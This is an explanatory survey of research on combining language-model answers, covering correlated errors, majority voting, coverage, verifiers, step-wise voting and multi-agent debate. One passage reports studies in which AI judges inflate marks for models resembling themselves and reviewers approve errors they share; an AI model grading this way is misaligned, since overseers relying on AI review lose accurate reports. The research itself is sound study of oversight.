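Errors are more likely to cancel when answers are numerical, because one agent can guess too high and another too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with 529 Fermi questions, which ask for estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small open models and measured each error in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1 and one ten times too low has an error of −1.

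Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, so 30 answers from one model were equivalent to only 1.10 independent answers. Between different models, the correlation was 0.591, which makes 30 answers equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. The models mostly erred in the same direction. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as if every answer were pulled towards about a million. This pull accounts for a median of only 17% of the error shared by a model's answers to the same question. A few questions with enormous answers inflate some of the correlations between models, but the correlations remain at 0.6 or more when Fortuna and Bertalanič limit the influence of those questions or remove the pull.

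*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) also found that models make similar errors in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of a "yes" for 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Taken at face value, this means the three models were as informative as about 1.2 forecasters with independent errors. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters for comparison, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

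But much of the 0.77 correlation would arise even without shared mistakes, because every forecast of an event is compared with the same outcome. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so a surprise pushes everyone's error in the same direction. Suppose two people forecast a series of fair coin tosses, and both say about 50%, with independent random variation (a standard deviation of 10 percentage points). The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each person's variation adds 0.01, so their errors correlate at 0.25 / 0.26 = 0.96 even though they share no mistakes.

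The human forecasts on Metaculus help to separate the error caused by surprising outcomes from the models' own mistakes. Their mean squared error on the same questions was 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. If surprise alone produces an error of roughly 0.084, it accounts for about half of the models' squared error and would by itself produce a correlation of around 0.5 between their errors. This split is rough because the human forecasters could follow the news as events unfolded. Still, the models probably share some mistakes that surprise doesn't explain. All three overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and surprises should mostly cancel out over hundreds of questions.

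### Why the errors overlap

Models could make the same mistakes because they learned the same falsehoods or because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli tried to separate the two causes by using disagreement among the human annotators to measure difficulty. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs of similar difficulty, which keeps the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between the judges. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. With ten levels of difficulty instead of three, difficulty explained 13.5% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the estimate for independent judges. On the other tests, it explained at most about a third.

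But human disagreement is an imperfect gauge, because a sentence that people find clear can still confuse a model. Fortuna and Bertalanič used a better one. They had each model answer every question about 350 times and calculated its typical error on that question directly. Once they subtracted this typical error, the errors of agents running on the same model no longer correlated. The remaining correlations ranged from −0.010 to 0.032, so the whole overlap between copies of one model comes from the questions.

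The overlap in errors is a problem even if question difficulty causes it. On the Fermi questions, a model's answers to the same question cluster around a wrong value, so averaging them removes the scatter but does not reduce the gap between that value and the truth.

Errors can also correlate because one kind of answer is easier to recognize than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a court in which guilt is easier to detect than innocence. Jurors who never meet will still tend to be right together when the defendant is guilty and wrong together when the defendant is innocent. Kohli's judges showed a similar bias. "Contradiction" was the right label for only 16.5% of the pairs, but choosing it accounted for 51% of the errors on pairs that every judge got wrong.

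Faulty answer keys may also make models appear to share errors, because models that all give the right answer are all marked wrong when the key is wrong. Kohli's main test could have this problem, since it deliberately includes many pairs on which people disagree. At least 80% of the annotators chose the same label for only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. On those 179, the nine judges were worth 2.67 effective votes, more than on the full set but still far from nine. On RewardBench, whose answers are more clear-cut, the figure was even lower than on the main test.

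The other studies also contain bad questions, but too few to explain the results. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the Fermi answers as possible mistakes, and removing them changed the models' average shared error per question by 5.3%. On the Colombian benchmark, two of the ten hardest questions refer to a resolution that the models couldn't see, and another has an answer option that reads "thirty percent (10%)". The vote of 15 models was wrong on about 48 questions, so discarding all ten would still leave most of the errors.

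The remaining possible causes lie in the models themselves. Spiro suggests that they may make the same mistakes because they learn from much the same internet text, because developers train them on similar human feedback, or because nearly all use the transformer design. None of the studies isolates these causes. Doing so would require models that differ in only one respect, such as their training data, but commercial models differ in many respects at once.

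### Whether mixing models or prompts helps

Different models make less correlated errors than copies of one model do. On the Fermi questions, mixing models lowered the correlation from 0.906 to 0.591, which raises the ceiling from 1.1 effective votes to 1.7. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than that of panels of copies of each model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a panel of copies of the best model. Mixing can therefore help developers who don't know which model is best, but those who do know would do as well to use only that model.

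Choosing models from different developers adds little independence. In Kohli's panel, two judges from the same developer correlated at about 0.436 and two from different developers at 0.389. The three most similar pairs of judges all came from different developers, and the most similar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.603. Kohli also formed a panel of seven from the best judge from each developer. This panel had 1.93 effective votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44, higher than in the original panel. The better judges apparently failed on the same difficult items.

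Kim and colleagues found that models with shared origins agree more often on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by another 7.6, with other characteristics held constant. On HELM, having the same developer raised it by only 2.2 points. These effects are small compared with the agreement between unrelated models, which was already far above chance. A developer's name is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will make different mistakes, and it is better to measure the overlap directly on questions with known answers.

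*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that if models err independently, a developer who can consult only k of them should choose the k most accurate. This rule can fail when the models' errors are correlated. A fourth model that repeats the mistakes of the first three adds almost nothing, however accurate it is, and a less accurate model that makes different mistakes may add more.

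The number of effective votes on Kohli's panel stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels or made the judges' answers more random. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, the correlation rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. All nine judges received the same prompt in each test, and giving each agent a different one might make their errors less alike. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried this on Fermi questions and saw some improvement, but not enough to rule out chance after accounting for the number of comparisons they made.

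### Whether better models are more alike

If models become more alike as they improve, panels of future models will have fewer effective votes. This is hard to test because accurate models often agree just by being right. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, while two that are each 50% accurate agree only half the time.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this by comparing the agreement they observe with the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show. Their measure is

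κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models. Two 90% models that agree on 91% of yes-or-no questions score (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For two equally accurate models that each commit to one answer, this is the same number as their error correlation. With more options, the measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it can also use the probability that a model assigns to each option.

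Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models were more similar on both benchmarks. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models that had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. A preliminary check of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, suggested that a different design may not be enough to make models less similar.

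Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their own measure. On HELM, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. This increase is roughly six times the effect of having the same developer. Partial knowledge may explain some of it. A good model can rule out absurd options even when it doesn't know the answer, and if only one plausible wrong option remains, good models that get the question wrong will all choose it.

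The Colombian benchmark adds little to the earlier evidence for the trend. Its strongest models gave the most similar answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 resembled Gemini 3.1 Pro more than it resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Manrique and colleagues grouped the models by raw agreement, which is high for any two accurate models. The studies that correct for accuracy date from 2025 and tested models that are now at least a generation old.

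Newer panels can make fewer mistakes even when their models are more similar. If two models each have an accuracy of 0.7 and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.21 = 15.3% of questions. If their accuracy rises to 0.9 and the correlation doubles to 0.6, both are wrong on 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%. However, the second model becomes less useful as a check on the first, because it is right on only 36% of the first model's errors, down from 49%.

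Shared mistakes also make it less useful for one agent to review another's work, because the reviewer is likely to approve errors it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that a model that marks others against its own answers overstates the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the same developer. When Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key, every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Meta model was ten percentage points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

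### What a unanimous answer is worth

A panel can be wrong even when all its members agree, which is when people tend to trust it most. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs in the main test and wrong on 9.1% of those, or about one in 11. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges who all agreed would be wrong about 0.02% of the time, or once in 5,000 cases.

Unanimity was still informative. Kohli found that the nine judges were right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed, while a single judge was right only 67.5% of the time on average. Agreement between two independent judges would be about as reliable. If each has an accuracy of 0.675 and divides its errors evenly between the two wrong labels, both are right with probability 0.675² = 0.456 and both choose the same wrong label with probability 2 × 0.1625² = 0.053, so they are right 89.6% of the time when they agree.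 The effective number of votes, 2.18, does not guarantee such a close match, but here it is a good guide to how reliable the panel's agreement was.

Unanimity can be more reliable when the models are more accurate or the panel is larger. All 15 models were right on 95 of the Colombian law questions and all were wrong on five, so when they agreed they were right at least 95% of the time. But if a model gives nearly the same answer on every run, a unanimous panel of its copies provides hardly more evidence than a single copy. As Sasahara and colleagues point out, a user can't tell from the votes alone whether a unanimous panel is right.

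Disagreement among judges helps show where to look for mistakes. At least one of Kohli's nine judges dissented on 681 pairs, and the panel was right on 63.1% of them. A person who checked all 681 would have found about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. In the other 29, all nine judges chose the same wrong label.

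## What happens to accuracy as more votes are collected

Although language models share many mistakes, early experiments with voting produced large gains. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency, a plurality vote over one model's answers, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They showed the model a few worked examples so that it would reason step by step, collected 40 chains of reasoning for each question, and counted only the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% with a single greedy answer to 74.4% with voting.

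Wang and colleagues thought that many chains of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. They also tried giving more weight to chains the model rated as more probable. Accuracy was almost the same (74.1%), because the model rated nearly all its chains about equally probable.

In *More Agents Is All You Need*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the same approach on more kinds of tasks, with up to 40 answers per question. On programming tasks, they chose the program whose text was most similar to the others, because two programs seldom match word for word.

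| Test | Llama2-70B, one answer | Llama2-70B, 40 answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 40 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 54% | 74% | 73% | 85% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5% | 11% | 29% | 39% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 55% | 60% | 59% | 70% |
| Chess (tracking a position) | 12% | 13% | 51% | 55% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 24% | 33% | 67% | 73% |

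Voting over 40 answers raised Llama2-13B's GSM8K score from 35% to 59%, above the 54% that the larger Llama2-70B scored with one answer. The smaller model matched the larger one with about 15 answers. But computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so 15 answers from the smaller model took nearly three times as much computation as one from the larger.

Later work suggests that most of the gain comes early. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) repeated the method with 1 to 25 agents, stopping at 25 because results in preliminary tests had stabilized well before that point. *OMIBench* (2026) reports that accuracy on olympiad problems with several images was still rising at 16 answers. It rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of answers doubled, so each gain required twice as many additional answers as the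 one before.

### When extra votes lower accuracy

Accuracy can also fall as votes accumulate. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, gave GPT-3.5 four sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, which had 500 factual claims to verify, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes grew from 2 to 1,000. The cause was the mixture of easy and hard questions described earlier. On one easy claim, the model gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so more votes made the panel more reliable. On one hard claim, it was right 34% of the time and gave a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large panel was almost certain to be wrong.

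For questions with two possible answers, Chen and colleagues derive the panel size at which accuracy peaks. Suppose that a share α of the questions are easy, with accuracy p₁ above 1/2, and the rest are hard, with accuracy p₂ below 1/2. If accuracy rises at first and later falls, the best number of votes is approximately

n* = 2 × log[(α / (1 − α)) × (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂)] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

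In the earlier example, accuracy was 0.85 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half. The formula gives 3.96, and the nearest odd number, 3, is indeed the best panel size. If 70% of the questions were easy, the best size would be 7.

Accuracy can also fall slightly before rising. If agents have an accuracy of 0.65 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half, one agent scores 37.5%, three score 37.3% and five score 38.7%, and the score then climbs towards 50%. To find the best number of votes, Chen and colleagues suggest asking a small set of questions with known answers many times and fitting a curve to the results. On artificial data with two levels of difficulty, their method found the best number every time.

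### Finding a right answer and choosing it

As a panel grows, the accuracy of its vote can level off even while the added agents correctly answer questions that no earlier agent got right. A panel's *coverage* is the share of questions that at least one agent answers correctly. Coverage is the highest accuracy the panel can reach by choosing one of its members' answers. How close it gets depends on *selection*, which is how it chooses among those answers.

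Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (*Large Language Monkeys*, 2024) compared coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, with the accuracy of the answers selected. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a sample of MATH problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 answers to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest gain in accuracy from any selection method was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The methods included majority voting and reward models, which are trained to score answers.

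An invented question shows why. Suppose that an agent gives the right answer 5% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Among 100 agents, at least one is right with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%, but the wrong answer is practically certain to win the vote. Over a set of questions, coverage with n agents is

1 − the average of (1 − p_k)^n,

where p_k is an agent's accuracy on question k. Coverage therefore approaches the share of questions that the model ever gets right, whereas the vote approaches the share on which the right answer is the most common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the difference between coverage and selection the "identifiability gap", and conclude that a vote has usually settled within a few dozen samples.

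Each further gain in coverage also takes more attempts. If agents had a 0.5 chance of answering each question correctly, ten agents would cover 99.9% of the questions. If the chance were 0.9 for half the questions and 0.1 for the other half, the average would be the same, but ten agents would cover only 82.6%, because the hard half takes many more attempts. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easy problems are solved, each further problem often takes exponentially more computation. Bay and Yearick show that under one common model of difficulty, the share of unsolved problems shrinks in proportion to n^(−a), where n is the number of attempts and a depends on how many very hard problems there are. Halving the number of unsolved problems takes four times as many attempts if a is 0.5, and sixteen times as many if a is 0.25.

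A model can reach high coverage without being able to solve the problems. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems that Brown and colleagues used in one attempt and reached 57% coverage with 10,000 attempts. Many of its right answers were probably lucky guesses, since the solutions to these problems are often short numbers.

In their 2026 paper on task types, Fortuna and Bertalanič compared coverage with voting in 13 open models, using panels of up to 30 copies. Averaged over the models, coverage rose by 5 to 20 percentage points, while voting accuracy hardly rose at all.

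| Test | One agent's accuracy | Coverage of 30 agents | Change in vote accuracy from 2 agents to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.3% | 54.4% | +0.3 points |
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with larger numbers) | 18.0% | 28.9% | +1.0 |
| MATH-500 | 29.7% | 47.1% | +1.3 |
| MMLU-Hard | 52.4% | 67.7% | +0.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 83.1% | 88.4% | +0.8 |

These gains are far smaller than those Wang and colleagues reported, mainly because of the prompt. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked for the answer first and the reasoning afterwards, so most of the models gave nearly the same answer on every run, and voting could correct few errors. Two of the 13 models reason before answering regardless of the prompt, and voting with 30 agents raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. For the other 11, accuracy changed by at most 1 point in either direction.

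Making answers more random does not replace reasoning. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the randomness setting of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, its coverage rose but its vote accuracy stayed the same, because the new right answers were too rare to win the vote.

### What a reliable checker changes

If a program can test each answer, the right one doesn't have to be popular. A developer can run agents until one of them passes the test, and the panel's accuracy then equals its coverage. Brown and colleagues tried this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports whose fixes can be tested automatically. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt and 56% in up to 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% in one attempt. Several attempts with a cheaper model could also cost less than one with an expensive model. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the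 bugs for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

The benchmark's tests both selected and graded these fixes, so the 56% includes any wrong fix that passed. Such mistakes matter more on hard problems. Suppose that 1% of an agent's attempts are correct, and that a test suite passes every correct attempt and 1% of the wrong ones. Correct and wrong attempts would pass about equally often, so the first attempt to pass would be correct only about half the time. Adding agents would raise the chance that some attempt passes without making the first passing attempt more likely to be correct. If the test suite passed only one wrong attempt in 10,000, the first to pass would be correct 99% of the time.

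Proof checkers such as Lean, which Brown and colleagues also used, come closest to the ideal. Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so thousands of failed attempts waste computation but do no other harm. It doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant to prove. As Bay and Yearick point out, most tasks have no such checker, and accuracy on those tasks depends on how the final answer is selected.

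### Choosing among answers that nobody can count

Agents that write essays or plans rarely produce the same text twice, so counting matching answers doesn't work. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared other ways of combining such answers on 42 tasks, ranging from debugging to poetry and medical ethics. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote an answer. Then either three other models acted as judges and picked the best one, the agents voted for the best, or Claude Sonnet blended all three into a new text. The same three judges compared each result with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means the two were equally good.

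When a panel of judges had also picked the answer they were judging, they were in effect approving their own choice. Maryanskyy and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with judges who had not helped pick the answer.

| Agents and method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong models, judges pick | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three strong models, agents vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
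| Three strong models, answers blended | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Three copies of Claude Opus, judges pick | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Two strong models and Claude Haiku, judges pick | 0.929 | 0.726 |

The methods ranked in almost the same order, with blending still last, but the advantage of picking over a single answer shrank by nearly two-thirds. Blending may have lost partly because Claude Sonnet wrote the blended texts, while Claude Opus, a larger model, wrote the answers they competed against. The single Opus answer also used much less computation than any of the panels.

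Maryanskyy and colleagues explain the results with a simple model of selection. Let M be the average quality of a panel's answers and O the expected quality of its best answer. A selector of skill s, where 0 means picking at random and 1 means always finding the best, produces an average quality of

Q = s × O + (1 − s) × M.

A mixed panel beats the best single model only if s is greater than (B − M) / (O − M). For example, if the best model averages 8 out of 10 (B), the panel averages 7 (M) and the panel's best answer averages 9 (O), the selector's skill (s) has to exceed 0.5. Below that, the developer would do better to use the best model alone. Adding a weaker model lowers M but may raise O, which could explain why replacing GPT-5.4 with the cheaper Claude Haiku improved the results. Maryanskyy and colleagues did not plan that comparison in advance and treat it as exploratory.

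The independent judges called every comparison between copies of Claude Opus a tie. Copies do differ on problems with definite answers. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks and found that the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts was on average 14.4 points higher than the share solved in a single attempt. A judge can use such differences only if it can recognize a right answer.

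### Averaging estimates

Fortuna and Bertalanič distinguish two kinds of group task, using terms from the psychologist Ivan Steiner's 1972 classification. In a *disjunctive* task, such as a maths problem, the group succeeds if one member finds the solution and the others recognize it. In a *compensatory* task, such as guessing a weight, the group averages its members' estimates instead of choosing one, so that high and low errors cancel.

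An average can be closer to the truth than any of the estimates in it, whereas a vote can only return an answer that some agent gave. As described earlier, however, one model's answers to a Fermi question cluster around a wrong value. If b is the model's typical error on a question and σ² is the variance of its answers around their average, the mean squared error of n averaged answers is

the average of b² + (the average of σ²) / n.

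Adding agents reduces only the error that varies between them, not the error they share. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, shared error made up about 87% of the squared error, measured in powers of ten, so even an unlimited number of copies could remove only about 13%. Going from one agent to 30 raised the percentage of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth from 31.6% to 33.4%. At least one of the 30 agents was that close on 57.3% of the questions, but averaging doesn't reveal which one.

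Mixing models helped more with averages than with votes. Averaging estimates from five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each gave an error of 1.45 powers of ten on Fermi questions, compared with 1.80 for the best single model. On the disjunctive tasks, a vote among the same five scored 39.8%, 7.8 points above their average score but 2.5 points below the best model's. When estimates are averaged, one model's overestimate can offset another's underestimate, but in a vote, a weaker model's wrong answer counts as much as a better model's right one.

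This result favors mixing models more than the pair's other study of Fermi questions did, in which no mixture was significantly better than copies of the best model. The two studies used different sets of models, and the newer one capped errors at three powers of ten, which may explain part of the difference. The answer key is also unreliable. Some of its values are absurd, such as the one for the number of a person's ancestors, and on 27% of the questions the models' median estimate differed from the key by more than a factor of a thousand. Leaving those questions out raised all the scores but did not make averaging copies much more useful.

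### Voting on every step of a long task

The strongest case for more agents comes from a task in which a single mistake ruins the result. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right completes 1,000 steps without error only 37% of the time, and has practically no chance of completing a million. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved this problem by having agents vote on every step (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025).

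The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each agent received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to give only the next move and the resulting position. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning.

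At each step, agents voted until one answer led every other by k votes, and that answer passed to the next step. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k), the formula given earlier for a majority that leads by k votes. The probability of completing a task of s steps without an error is that probability raised to the power s. With p = 0.999 and a million steps, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of no errors, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and completed the puzzle without an error.

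The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At the same accuracy, a lead of four is enough for a 95% chance of completing a billion steps. Each step takes about k / (2p − 1) votes on average, so at an accuracy of 0.999 the million-step task needs little more than three million votes. Most steps end after three matching votes, and the few on which agents disagree take more. *EMS* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary panels by asking the agents one at a time and stopping early. If the first five of nine agents agree, for example, the other four can't change the result.

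The method would not work if each agent made many moves between votes. If two agents each made 1,000 moves with an accuracy of 0.999 per move, both would get every move right only about 14% of the time, and if they made different mistakes, their answers would not match. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

The puzzle suited voting because each step had one correct answer that was easy to compare with others. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out, which a short program could do too. Many real tasks have neither a known plan nor steps with a single right answer. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let agents vote on how to divide a problem as well, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

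The right answer also has to be the most common one on every step, however high the average accuracy is. Suppose one step out of the million has an accuracy of 0.4 and only one wrong alternative. With a lead of three votes, the right answer wins that step only 23% of the time, so the whole task succeeds at most 23% of the time. Raising the lead to six would make the other steps more reliable, but it would lower the task's maximum success rate to 8%.

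Meyerson and colleagues found steps on which errors clustered, and one step needed 18 rounds of votes. To reduce shared errors, they discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. At first they had used a program to repair badly formatted answers, but the first two votes on a step were then both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding the answers made this less common.

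### How many approvals to require

Many panels decide whether to accept something, such as a change to a program, and the two possible mistakes may differ in cost. A rule that requires k approvals out of n becomes safer against bad proposals as k rises, but rejects more good ones. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, study how to choose k when agents' errors are correlated, and when they may be more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, or the reverse. They measure the loss from a rule as

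the share of good proposals rejected + κ × the share of bad proposals accepted,

where κ reflects how common bad proposals are and how much more it costs to accept a bad one than to reject a good one.

Suppose five agents vote, κ is 2, and each agent approves 80% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones. Even with these rates fixed, the best rule depends on whether the agents err together. If they err independently, the best rule is a simple majority of three. If they all vote the same way on bad proposals but independently on good ones, a quarter of the bad proposals get five approvals and the rest get none. Requiring more than one approval then stops no more bad proposals and only rejects more good ones, so the best rule is to accept any proposal with at least one approval. If the agents instead vote identically on good proposals and independently on bad ones, the best rule is to require all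 five approvals.

Real correlations are less extreme. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked factual claims, worked solutions to maths problems, programs and answers to questions about common misconceptions. They estimated each model's error rates and correlations on half the items, used these to choose vote thresholds for panels of three to nine agents, and tested the thresholds on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 (lower is better). Choosing the threshold according to how serious each kind of mistake was, while assuming independent errors, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for correlation reduced it to 50.77 and changed the threshold in 41% of cases. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering the seriousness of mistakes, which doesn't require measuring correlations.

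Correlated errors can make unanimous approval weaker evidence that a proposal is good than approval with one dissenter. In another invented example, nine agents each approve a good proposal with probability 0.75, independently of one another. Each agent approves most bad proposals with probability 0.2, but 5% of bad proposals contain a flaw so well hidden that each agent approves them with probability 0.98. Exactly eight approvals are then about 29 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one, but nine are only 1.8 times as likely, because nine agents usually raise at least one objection to a good proposal and none to one with a hidden flaw.

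Li and Hai prove that this reversal can occur when errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, and give a nine-agent example. No rule of the form "at least k approvals" can account for it, because any such rule that accepts eight approvals also accepts nine. The reversal is not the normal case, however. Kohli's nine judges, for instance, were right much more often when unanimous than when split.

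## What changes when agents read each other's answers

When agents vote separately, one that has worked out the right answer can't explain it to the others. In the earlier question, a shop cuts a price by 20% and then raises it by 20%. Two of three agents conclude that the price hasn't changed, so a vote would be wrong. The third writes that a price of 100 falls to 80, then rises by 20% of 80, which is 16, to 96.

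In a debate, each agent receives the question again, along with the other agents' answers and reasons, then keeps or changes its own answer. The agents usually revise at the same time, so each reads what the others wrote in the previous round. After one or more rounds, a vote on the latest answers decides the result.

The two mistaken agents may check the arithmetic and correct themselves, which makes the vote right. But the third may instead abandon its own correct calculation because the other two agree, and the vote is then unanimous but still wrong.

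### When revision helps

Whether a round of debate makes the agents more accurate depends on how often each kind of change happens. Let c be the share of wrong answers that agents correct, and d the share of right answers that they give up. If a share p of the answers was right before the round, the share afterwards is

p′ = p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × c.

Discussion raises accuracy if c/d is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the agents' initial accuracy, c is the share of wrong answers they correct, and d is the share of right answers they give up. Suppose agents correct 30% of wrong answers and give up 10% of right ones. If 60 answers in 100 were right, the agents lose 6 and gain 12, which leaves 66. If 90 were right, they lose 9 and gain 3, which leaves 84. At these rates, discussion helps agents that are less than 75% accurate and harms those that are more accurate. Agents that start at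 90% improve only if they are more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to give up a right one.

Reading one another's answers can make each agent more accurate without improving the group's answer. If five independent agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, their majority is right 83.7% of the time. If all five then read one another's answers and switch to the most common one, each agent's accuracy rises to 83.7%, but the majority answer stays the same. A fair test of discussion therefore compares the final vote with a vote on the answers the agents gave before reading one another's.

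### Debate against a plain vote

Du, Li and colleagues popularized the method in 2023 with *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, which reported gains on factual questions and mathematics. Later researchers asked how much of the benefit comes from the discussion and how much from the vote that ends it. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li gave seven sets of questions to groups of five copies of a small model and compared several forms of debate with a vote on the copies' first answers.

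| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, each agent reads all the others | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Two rounds, each agent reads only some of the others | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Two rounds, a central agent combines the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Five rounds, each agent reads all the others | 70.5% | 67.6% |

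The plain vote had the best average for both models. For Qwen, the vote's whole lead over the two-round debate came from one set of arithmetic problems, on which the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73%. For Llama, the vote beat the two-round debate on five of the seven sets.

Choi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, debate leaves an agent's expected accuracy unchanged. Their model works like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each agent's urn holds 7 balls for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right 70% of the time. It then adds a matching ball for each answer it reads, including its own. If five agents start with identical urns and read all five answers, an average of 3.5 answers are right, so each urn then holds an average of 10.5 right balls out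 of 15, still 70%. The agent's accuracy is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

The proof assumes that the answers an agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. It also assumes that agents only count answers and never weigh the reasons for them, so a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. Debate is attractive because an agent may recognize a better argument. The second assumption rules this out, so the proof can't show that it doesn't happen in real models. But in the experiments, the average accuracy of the five agents barely changed from round to round, as the theory predicts.

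If discussion leaves the agents' average accuracy unchanged, it tends to make their vote worse. Agents that read the same five answers shift in the same direction, so their errors become correlated. In the urn example, the vote is right 83.7% of the time before the exchange and 82.6% after one round. If the agents kept exchanging answers until they all agreed, and their average accuracy still hadn't changed, the vote would be right only 70% of the time, the same as one agent. This may have happened when Qwen agents debated arithmetic problems, where debate lowered the vote's accuracy from 99% to 76%, close to a single agent's 81%.

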